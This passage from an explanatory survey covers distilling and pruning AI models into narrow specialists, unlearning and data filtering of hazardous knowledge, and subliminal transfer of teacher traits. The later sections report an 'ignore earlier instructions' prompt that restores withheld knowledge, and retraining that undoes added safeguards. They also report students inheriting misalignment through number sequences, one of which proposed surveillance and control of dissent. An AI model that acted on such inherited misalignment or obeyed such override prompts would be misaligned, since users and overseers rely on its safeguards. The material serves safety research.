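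Developers can also protect general ability from the start. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a model that Alibaba adapted for buying industrial parts. About 60 billion of the 100 billion tokens collected for its further pretraining were general text, and the general share of the training mixture rose to 80% in the final phase. The finished model scored 89.0% on MMLU, compared with 90.1% for the official general release built on the same base model. The gap was larger on a set of graduate-level science questions, at 78.3% against 84.2%. These differences are only a rough guide to how much general ability was lost through specialization, because the official scores came from a different test setup and Alibaba did not run the same tests on the base model.

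## Whether a narrow skill can be learned without broad training

Most of the students described so far inherited their weights from a general model, along with some of its other abilities. A developer who wants none of those other abilities could start from random weights and train only on the task. This works only if the network can learn the task without broader training. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that their networks could not learn this way.

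### A task made of smaller tasks

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In this task, the label is the parity of the bits at certain positions, and the network has to learn which positions from labeled examples. Each input starts with control bits, which switch subtasks on and off, followed by the task bits. Each subtask has its own positions, and when several subtasks are on, the label is the parity of the bits at all their positions.

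Suppose the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1. Subtask A uses positions 1 and 4, and subtask B uses positions 2 and 6.

| Control bits | Subtasks on | Positions that count | Bits at those positions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | A | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 | B | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | A and B | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

A network that can already do tasks A and B has a shortcut to the combined label, because that label is the parity of the separate labels, 0 and 1.

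The experiment had four subtasks, each using four of 64 task bits, so the combined task depended on 16 bits. When the training data included both the subtasks and the combined task, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task within 2 billion examples. Those that succeeded typically did so within 200 million. When the data contained only the combined task, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples.

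There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64. A network that uses only 15 of the 16 right positions guesses no better than chance, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. Training normally improves a network through many small adjustments that each lower the loss a little, but here almost no small adjustment lowers it. Each subtask is much easier, because there are only about 635,000 ways to choose four positions. Once the network can do all four subtasks, it only has to compute the parity of their four results.

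If this explanation is right, a network with two hidden layers should have an advantage, because it can compute the subtasks in the first layer and combine them in the second. It did learn much faster than a network with one hidden layer, which mastered the combination in 19 of 40 runs. Widening the single layer until both designs had about the same number of parameters did not help (16 of 40). But even the one-layer networks did far better than networks trained only on the combination. As Michaud and colleagues point out, broad training must therefore have some benefit that doesn't come from building one skill on another.

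Real language models also tend to learn parts before wholes. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining. They tested 76 tasks that combined simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and writing it in capitals. Of these, 54 emerged no earlier than their parts, and the order in which skills emerged was similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.81). This fits the idea of a hierarchy but doesn't show that the parts were necessary, since nobody trained a model without them. The other 22 combined tasks emerged before at least one of their parts.

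Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know whether real tasks produce effects as strong. Parity is an extreme case because a partial solution does no better than chance. A headline classifier that has learned only that "acquires" usually signals an acquisition already does better than chance and can improve from there.

### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

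If a skill needs broad training, a developer can train a general model first and then try to extract the skill from it. Michaud and colleagues compared ways of doing this on the even digits in MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that Hinton and colleagues had used. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons. The researchers recorded how many neurons and training examples each small network needed to classify even digits with 97% accuracy.

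Pruning the general network and then retraining it took fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch, especially when the small network was relatively large. It also produced smaller networks, and only aggressive pruning consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

In the second comparison, the narrow task was predicting the next token in Python files from GitHub. The researchers pruned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and retrained it on Python. They also trained new networks from random weights, some on the files alone and some on the soft targets of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The pruned models needed much less Python text than new networks of the same size to reach the same loss.

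This result mostly measures the benefit of starting from a pretrained model, so it doesn't show that pruning transfers a skill better than distillation. The pruned models kept weights that Meta had already trained on an enormous amount of text, while the distilled students started from scratch, and the comparison doesn't count that earlier training. Starting from pretrained weights may also preserve skills the developer wanted to remove. Developers can combine pruning and distillation, as the NVIDIA team did.

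The choice of what to prune mattered little. The researchers estimated how much removing each component would change the loss on Python. Targeted pruning removed the components with the smallest estimates, while random pruning ignored the estimates. Targeted pruning did less damage at first, but retraining closed the gap. In one pair of models, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the targeted model matched the original's loss of about 1.3, and the random one reached 1.301.

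Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model has no distinct set of "Python" neurons that this method can find. They think a network spreads each feature over many neurons, which each contribute to many features. If so, removing a tenth of the neurons would slightly weaken many skills instead of deleting a few, and retraining would restore the skills used on the new data.

However, the targeting was partly ineffective. The estimates correlated well with the true effect of removing a neuron (0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all with that of removing a channel (0.05), so "targeted" pruning of channels was close to random. The researchers also acknowledge that their pruning method was simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

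Training can also push a skill into fewer neurons. In the parity networks, plain pruning often left part of an unwanted skill behind. Michaud and colleagues kept training these networks on the wanted skill, but added a penalty that drives all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. This shut down neurons that weren't needed for that skill, and afterwards they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. In the Llama model, the same penalty made the network easier to prune but slightly worse at Python, and pruning without the penalty was more efficient overall.

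These experiments show how to make a small model good at a task, but not whether the result is narrow, because they did not test whether any of the pruned digit or Python models had lost their other abilities. They also used the same training settings for language models of every size, which probably made all of them perform worse than they could have. Better settings might shrink the advantage of pruning.

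### Whether a teacher can replace broad training

A student model might be able to skip broad training because its teacher has already had it, but this seems to depend on what the teacher provides.

Soft targets from a finished teacher help little with parity. The two possible answers have no similarities for soft targets to reveal, and a teacher that has mastered the task gives the right answer a probability of nearly 1. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues proved in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) that a student learning the parity of k bits out of d from a nearly perfect teacher needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as dᵏ⁻¹, just as it would with ordinary labels.

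A half-trained teacher is more useful because its predictions correlate with each relevant bit separately, so the student can find the bits one at a time. If the student learns first from the half-trained teacher and then from the finished one, the number of examples it needs grows only as d², where d is the total number of bits and the number of relevant bits, k, is fixed. With six relevant bits, going from 100 total bits to 1,000 multiplies the number of examples needed by about 100, compared with at least 100,000 if the student learns only from the finished teacher.

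The copy of the teacher used to help train the student has to be saved at the right time. In one experiment, the teacher's accuracy jumped after about 10 million training steps. A copy saved during the jump, at 10.2 million steps, enabled a much smaller student to reach 100% accuracy, but copies from 9.7 million and 10.8 million steps did not. The method also improved a small BERT model trained on Wikipedia and books, whose half-trained teacher relied more on neighboring words.

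The parity students trained only on the narrow task, so for them a graded series of teachers replaced broad training. But their teacher had also learned parity directly, using a very wide network. Panigrahi and colleagues did not test a skill that the teacher could learn only from broad data. The method also requires earlier versions of the teacher, and a company that sells access to a model normally offers only the finished version.

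Developers can more easily obtain written reasoning. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, split the calculation of the parity of eight bits into seven small steps. The model computes the parity of four pairs, combines these results into two, then combines those into one. Their model could learn any such parity in a single update when training supplied the correct result of every step. They also proved that training with slightly inaccurate gradients would fail in any reasonable number of updates if it supplied only final answers. An ordinary language model would need more than one update, because their result depends on a very simplified model with a built-in function for combining two bits.

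The reasoning steps are the smaller tasks, so a student that trains on them learns the parity of pairs and of groups of four as well as the final answer. The student still needs other skills, but a teacher's reasoning can limit them to the ones the task uses. It can do without unrelated knowledge, such as Roman history, although it may still gain abilities that are useful elsewhere.

For ordinary language modeling, a teacher mainly reduces the data or compute a student needs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distillation can't produce a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or compute. Distillation is more efficient only when the student's training budget is limited and the teacher already exists or has other uses. On the parity task, however, ordinary training could need more examples than anyone could ever process to match distillation.

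### Small models trained on teacher-written text

Language seems to require broad training more than most skills do. In 2023, models with about 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few coherent words, even after extensive training on web text. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether language itself was too hard for such small models, or whether their training data contained too wide a variety of facts for them to learn.

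Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Without further constraints, the models wrote much the same story over and over, so Eldan and Li required each story to include a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from a list of about 1,500 words. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained from scratch on these stories, wrote several paragraphs of fluent and mostly grammatical English.

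Reasoning took somewhat larger models. In one prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, her mother has refused her a dog, and the text ends with "so instead she asked". A 2.5-million-parameter model had Lily ask her mother for a dog again, while a 33-million-parameter model had her ask her father for a cat. Eldan and Li had narrowed the content of the stories much more than the skills needed to write them, which still included grammar, everyday facts and simple logic.

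The same year, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft applied the idea to programming in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). They trained phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes short Python functions. A final round of fine-tuning on exercises written by GPT-3.5 raised its score on HumanEval, a test of that skill, from 29% to 50.6%. GPT-3.5, which had also written phi-1's textbooks, scored 47%, and a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 33.6%.

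The training data in "Textbooks Are All You Need" was mostly code and discussion from the web, about 6 billion tokens of it, along with less than a billion tokens of teacher-written textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises. A classifier trained on GPT-4's judgments selected the web material for its educational value. In tests with a 350-million-parameter model, this filtering raised the HumanEval score from 12.2% to 17.7%. Adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%, so at that stage the model gained more from the selection of human-written code than from the text the teacher wrote.

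Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta later tested teacher-written text by training more than 1,000 models from scratch (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). Models trained only on generated textbooks were notably worse at predicting varied English text than those trained on web pages. Given a large data budget, models trained on one-third teacher-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on ordinary web pages alone. This doesn't contradict the phi-1 result, because narrow training data hurts a model most when the test is broad. Kang and colleagues measured prediction across many kinds of writing and left out code and mathematics.

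*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, describes models trained from scratch only on text written by other models. A commercial-scale model was first used to train two smaller models to write questions, reasoning and answers. The two smaller models then produced almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents. It did much worse than a comparable Qwen model on tasks where broad web knowledge mattered.

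PleIAs set out to build general models and largely succeeded, so training a student entirely on a teacher's text doesn't make it narrow. The choice of topics has more effect on how narrow the student is. PleIAs drew mostly on articles from a list that Wikipedia's editors chose for its broad coverage, whereas the stories in *TinyStories* contain little that a small child wouldn't know.

Developers still build these narrower students. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) released 2 million simple stories each in English and Japanese, and found that models learned from them more efficiently than from the *TinyStories* data. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) describes a 52-million-parameter model trained from scratch on synthetic Romanian fables. These models start from random weights and their developers control the training text, so they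 come closer than pruned or fine-tuned students to what Drexler wants, a list of everything a system has been taught.

### Specialists without broad text

Some specialized models need no training on general text. Michaud and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example, and recent puzzle solvers are another, with much smaller networks. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few colored grids, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Most large language models of the time scored lower. The Tiny Recursive Model's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, learned from about 1,000 examples, without pretraining or written reasoning.

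The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a rough answer and improves it in up to 16 rounds. In each round, the same small network repeatedly updates a set of internal notes and then uses them to revise the answer, according to the contest organizers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. It also cites several analyses suggesting that the two-level design of the model's predecessor mattered little, and one that attributes the predecessor's ARC-AGI results mainly to repeated revision.

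Although solving Sudoku requires chaining many small deductions, the network can learn it without separate training on easier tasks, unlike the parity networks. This may be mainly because every correctly filled cell counts as progress, so the network gets useful feedback long before it can finish a puzzle, and because repeated revision lets it apply one simple skill many times.

Tasks expressed in ordinary language are harder to learn without broad training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) gives the example of BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial company Bloomberg trained from scratch in 2023. Bloomberg had 363 billion tokens of financial text, far more than most companies have for any specialty, and still combined it with a nearly equal amount of general text. The paper suggests that whether specialized pretraining is worthwhile depends on how much domain data a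 company has, how different that data is from web text, and how large and fast the model must be.

### Many skills or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end with two possible explanations for general models' abilities. A model may have learned many separate skills, each with its own circuit, or its intelligence may come mostly from a single algorithm that it applies to everything.

If the skills are separate, developers should be able to move only the circuits for one task into a small network. The specialist could match the general model at that task, but would learn an unrelated subject no faster than a network that had never been general. If the skills instead rely on one shared algorithm, any specialist that matches a general model on a hard task must contain that algorithm. Shrinking the specialist would then reduce its performance on its own task as well as on others, and a narrow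 model that is strong at mathematics could quickly learn chemistry from a few textbooks. Such a model would resemble the compact learner in Drexler's scheme, which was safe only as long as developers controlled what it was trained on.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can usually gain more by concentrating on one task than by using capacity on unrelated ones. Research cited in *It's All Training* offers some support, since mixing seven parts of junk with one part of useful text cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20. But the argument can be taken too far, because the parity networks that concentrated on one task were the ones that failed. The extra tasks in that experiment were components of the main task, and it is often hard to know in advance which real tasks are components of another.

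The evidence so far suggests that a narrow skill is easier to separate from general knowledge than from general reasoning. The headline classifier kept its accuracy while its scores on academic subjects fell to chance, and the Tiny Recursive Model never had any academic knowledge. When PleIAs retrained a model without the written reasoning, its recall of facts hardly changed, but its score on questions about nuclear engineering fell by 10 points. Training a half-pruned model to reason about headlines also improved its answers on unrelated subjects, which would be expected if these tasks use some of the same parts of the model.

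Headlines and Sudoku may be too easy to show which of the two explanations is right, because neither requires the abilities that make general models impressive. A better test would take a model that is strong at research mathematics or large programming projects, shrink it in stages, and measure how quickly each smaller version learns an unrelated subject. If that speed fell to the level of an untrained network while the original skill remained, strong specialists could be narrow both in what they can do and in what they can readily learn. If both declined together, developers would have to give up some of a specialist's skill to make it narrow.

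## What a pretrained starting point leaves in the student

A developer could keep students from inheriting a general model's other abilities by starting each one from random weights. Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, measured how much worse such students would perform. They trained students of 24 sizes, from 4 million to 110 million parameters, with a 340-million-parameter version of BERT as the teacher. Some students started from random weights and learned the teacher's soft targets, while others pretrained on books and Wikipedia before learning the same targets.

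On one task, judging the sentiment of Amazon book reviews, a pretrained student with 11 million parameters matched the teacher after training on 5 million reviews. A student with random weights needed ten times as many parameters and 8 million reviews to do the same, and it fell 4% short with only 1 million reviews. The type of text also mattered. A randomly initialized student distilled on Wikipedia paragraphs instead of reviews did worse than one trained directly on the labeled reviews without a teacher.

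Turc and colleagues also tried pretraining only the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this gave less than 24% of the benefit of pretraining the whole student. Most of the benefit therefore came from the layers above the embeddings, which also hold much of the rest of what the model has learned.

Most current students, including JD.com's search rankers and Ghita and colleagues' headline classifier, still start from pretrained weights.

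### Two students with the same outputs

A pretrained start can leave a lot hidden in a student, as an experiment by Lee and colleagues shows. They trained two students to imitate a model that had trained on about 1 billion tokens of English and no Korean. One student began as a copy of a bilingual model, trained on roughly 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. The other began from random weights. All the models had about 100 million parameters.

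Both students learned to match the English-only model's probabilities almost perfectly on both English and Korean text. Even the student that had previously learned Korean now predicted it as badly as a model that had never learned it.

The 500 steps of retraining on Korean used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training data. The formerly bilingual student recovered Korean quickly, while the other student improved slowly, at about the same rate as the English-only model.

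The same thing happened with arithmetic in models of about 300 million parameters, where the skills to keep were addition and subtraction. Even a model that had never learned multiplication and division reached about 50% accuracy on them during retraining.

### Suppressing a skill before distillation

Developers rarely have a teacher that never learned the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues also tried teachers trained to suppress it. One of their three methods, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on unwanted text and to keep its other predictions the same. The bilingual model's loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, about what blind guessing over its whole vocabulary would give, while its loss on English hardly changed. The arithmetic model's accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1%, but its accuracy on addition and subtraction also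 fell, from 88% to 80%.

A little retraining undid this suppression. The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a student with randomly initialized weights, using the full original mixture of text. These students relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

The exception was an arithmetic model treated with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes a model's internal representations of unwanted text towards a random direction. RMU had not suppressed multiplication and division well, and the student relearned them quickly.

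*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by one of the researchers, offers an explanation. A student with random starting weights has to learn everything from the teacher's outputs, so it isn't trained to develop the mechanisms for a skill that the teacher has but doesn't show in those outputs. A pretrained student already has the mechanisms, and training can just disconnect them from its output. The essay adds that traits also seem to pass from teacher to student only when the two share starting weights.

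### Mixing trained weights with noise

Distilling into random weights took about as much computing in these experiments as training a new model. To make it cheaper, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model only partly, then used an undamaged copy as the teacher to repair it. They call this method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It changes each weight θ to

θ′ = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

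where N is a random number of the kind used to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0, which leaves the weights alone, to 1, which erases them. β sets the size of the noise and was usually 0.1. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its random number is 0.2. With α = 0.6, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and the noise adds very little. In the researchers' tests, α also mattered much more than β.

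The damaged copy then trains on the suppressed model's outputs until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the wanted material or has gone through the original training data once.

To compare settings, Lee and colleagues scored each student from 0 to 1. A student scores 0 if it relearns the unwanted skill as well as a model that only had the skill suppressed, and 1 if it relearns it no better than a model that never saw the unwanted data. For example, if retraining brings the suppressed model to 80% accuracy, the unexposed model to 50% and an UNDO student to 65%, the student scores 0.5.

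More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. For Korean, α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as perfect filtering and retraining, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

One commenter on Lee and colleagues' post found these results underwhelming, because getting halfway to full robustness took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. The commenter had hoped for nearly full robustness at around 1%. The researchers replied that the exact percentages might not carry over to other models. They had expected distillation to need much less compute than pretraining, and suspected that they had not trained their original models for long enough. They and the commenter agreed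 that choosing more carefully which weights to damage might help. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar method, which resets one part of a classifier's weights and uses the previous version of the model as a teacher to restore performance on the classes it should keep.

### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on a more realistic problem, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology and computer security. A model that answers them correctly may also be able to provide dangerous information, though the answers themselves are not dangerous. A score above chance doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge of the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest of the four options scored 46% on the biology questions, compared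 with 25% for random guessing.

Lee and colleagues suppressed knowledge of biology or computer security in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They then multiplied every weight by 0.75, without adding noise, and distilled. In both subjects, the resulting model resisted relearning better than a model with suppression alone, under a range of retraining methods. However, it scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, and damaging the weights more lowered the score much further.

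| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

An α of 0.6 had worked well in the language and arithmetic experiments, but here it reduced the model to guessing. The researchers attribute this to too little training. Their small models had needed 20% to 35% of their original data to recover from that much damage. Google trained Gemma on 2 trillion tokens, but the researchers could distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. A company with more computing power and the original data might do better, but the experiment doesn't show that it would. After accounting for the lost general ability, UNDO was about as good as other methods of resisting relearning.

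### Whether removal needs a fresh start

*Bitter Lessons* argues that no method that takes little compute is likely to remove a skill from a trained network for good, because networks don't store each skill in its own set of weights. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) is evidence against this. It reports 50 attempts to remove knowledge from a model, each followed by the same retraining. Retraining could usually reverse removal that occurred after the model's loss on other text had risen by more than 0.1%, but earlier removal lasted.

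Both could be right about different kinds of ability. In the discussion of their post, Lee and colleagues suggested that single facts often depend on a small part of a network and should be easier to remove than a broad ability such as deception, which combines several other abilities.

Researchers also measure relearning in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes retraining a model on 80% of the removed facts and testing it on the other 20%, chosen to overlap with the first group as little as possible. If the model can answer questions about the 20%, it probably still held those facts before retraining. *SHRED* (2026) compares the model under test with one that never saw the removed material. Both train on the same 40 examples, and only improvement beyond that of the comparison model counts as a sign of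 leftover knowledge.

Resistance to prompting is a weaker result than resistance to retraining. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher was a model prompted to withhold what it knew about Harry Potter. The instruction cut its score on questions about the books from 40 to 4.5, but a second prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions raised the score to 37.6. The same second prompt raised the score of a student distilled from this teacher only from 6.0 to 7.3. The formerly bilingual student would probably have passed such a test too, since its outputs closely matched those of a model that knew no Korean.

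### What carries over to task-specific students

The formerly bilingual student recovered Korean quickly, even after training to predict it badly. A pretrained student that trains only on headlines may well keep more hidden knowledge than that student did.

Shrinking the student could affect whether removal lasts. *Bitter Lessons* argues that lasting removal requires substantial damage to the weights, though damage alone doesn't guarantee it. Ghita and colleagues did substantial damage by cutting a network to 16% of its size, but they ran no relearning test.

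Starting the student from random weights removes the inherited knowledge, but the teacher can still pass on some of its own. In ordinary task distillation, the teacher keeps its other skills. Lee and colleagues left the unwanted material out of the distillation data without changing the teacher. This worked for English and Korean, which have little text in common. It failed in a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, where the student still did well on the kind of story they had left out.

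They illustrate the problem with a company that has data centers in two cities. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that gives the first location. The training text still includes a sentence giving the second, and where that city's name appears, the teacher assigns a high probability to both cities. The student learns both locations from the soft targets.

Suppressing the teacher's skill doesn't always prevent this kind of leak. Lee and colleagues suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled that model into another small one. The student quickly relearned the ability. They say it would not have done so if they had removed the tree stories from the original training data.

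Leakage therefore seems to depend on how closely the unwanted material resembles the student's training text. Chemistry probably has little in common with a headline classifier's training text, which makes it more like the Korean case than the stories about trees. Bare labels should also leak less than soft targets or written reasoning.

The students in these experiments were also much broader than a headline classifier. They had the same architecture as their teachers and trained on the same wide range of text, so each was a general model without one skill. One reader of the researchers' post suggested going further and removing everything unrelated to accounting from a leading model, in stages, until it could no longer handle chemistry questions. One of the researchers guessed that such a model would outperform one trained only on permitted material, but expected complicated results. Suppressing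 everything except accounting would also require examples of everything else, which are much harder to collect than Korean text.

### Pretraining a base without the hazard

A developer can filter the base model's training data to avoid a particular hazard while keeping the benefits of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

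The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on the WMDP biology questions. A developer who makes a task-specific student by fine-tuning a model with added safeguards might therefore bring back the hazardous knowledge by accident, even if the task is harmless. Starting from a filtered model seems to avoid that danger.

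Filtering whole documents can miss short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they replaced medical tokens in the training data with a placeholder, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores in other subjects held up, apart from a slight drop in biology.

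All filters make mistakes, and a model can learn a good deal from a few missed documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in this case biology. Text labeled as biology can change only the reserved weights. Text labeled as safe trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off, and unlabeled text can change any weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Biology text that the classifier missed still tends to change mainly the reserved weights, so zeroing them also removes much of what the model learned from that text.

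Shilov and colleagues tested this on models with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They measured how much biology text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| How the developer removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Suppression after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
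| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was about as durable as the strictest filter and did less damage to general knowledge, but it made training on other subjects about 6% less efficient. As with filtering, the developer has to decide before training begins what to remove.

Pretraining a filtered base takes a lot of compute for a large student but much less for a small classifier. To find medical tokens, Rathi and Radford pretrained a 65-million-parameter model on educational web text and trained a simple classifier on its internal states. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.808, slightly above the 0.794 of one built on ModernBERT-large, a general model six times the size of theirs. A pair of 61-million-parameter models, one reading forwards and one backwards, reached 0.830. For jobs like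 this, a developer may not need to start from a general public model, and can choose all the text that goes into the base.

Filtering the text may not be enough to keep knowledge out of the base model if it also learns from a teacher during pretraining, as Meta's Muse Glimmer did. A teacher trained on unfiltered text could pass some of the missing knowledge to the student through its probabilities, as happened with the children's stories.

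Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant research abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered the biology questions well. An assistant that can search the web might look up what was filtered out of its training data, but a classifier that reads only headlines and outputs only labels has much less opportunity to do so.

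## Traits that pass through unrelated training data

A student model can pick up its teacher's traits from training text that contains no trace of them, so filtering the text may not keep out the teacher's bad habits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a *Nature* paper first posted in 2025. They found that a student could acquire its teacher's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers.

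### The basic experiment

Researchers first give a trait to a copy of an ordinary model, either by fine-tuning it or by using a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The prompt might tell the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining replies without the teacher's system prompt. The researchers then ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" A control student trains on numbers from an unmodified copy, which shows how much of any change comes from training on numbers alone.

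Cloud and colleagues also used code and written reasoning as training data, and some of their teachers were misaligned, meaning inclined to give harmful answers. Many of their experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1 models, which is no longer available. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) therefore repeated the animal experiment on models that anyone can download, using 10,000 filtered replies per teacher.

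The effect reappeared strongly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, more weakly in Google's Gemma and barely at all in Ministral, a French model. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. The Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher biased toward Trump named him in about 78%. But students of teachers biased toward elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from the control numbers, so a developer inspecting the data would probably notice nothing.

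Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, used a system prompt to make a Qwen teacher malicious. A student trained on numbers the teacher generated gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, compared with 0% before training. Several of the same researchers ran a larger test in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), putting 300 open questions to a student whose teacher had been told to be evil. Language model judges rated 33.7% of its answers unsafe, compared with 2.0% for the control student. Human judges rated 38.0% and 3.3% unsafe, respectively. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student proposed surveillance and control of dissent.

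These experiments count unsafe answers to open-ended questions. They don't measure whether a student model cheats to score well on its training task (reward hacking), behaves differently when it recognizes a test (evaluation awareness), or keeps up a deception over a whole task. They are only indirect evidence about those traits.

Abilities can also pass through number sequences. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on grade-school mathematics and had it write number sequences. Students trained on these sequences improved at grade-school problems and at harder competition problems. Students trained on shuffled pairings of prompts and replies improved much less.

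A student may also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences spread to similar ones, and that a student's preference for a related color can rise more than its preference for the teacher's favorite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers represented unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait, even when the teacher hated the thing in question. Yet students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favorite animal in sampled answers, so a test of stated preferences can miss a change inside the model.

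### Why imitation can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data could have this effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step to reduce a loss L, which might measure how far the teacher's answers are from favoring owls. Its weights become θ₀ + εd, where ε is a small number and d = −∇L(θ₀) is the direction that reduces L fastest.

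This step also slightly changes the teacher's output on an unrelated input x. The change is about εJd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output on x with respect to each weight. The student, still at θ₀, now trains to match the teacher's output on x. If its own loss is half the squared error, its first step points in the direction

s = εJᵀJd

A step of size η in this direction changes the owl loss by approximately

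ΔL ≈ −η d · s = −ηε‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so, to first order, imitating the teacher on any input x can't raise the owl loss. It lowers the loss unless Jd is zero, that is, unless the teacher's step had no first-order effect on its output for x. Soft targets add a factor to the formula but do not change its sign.

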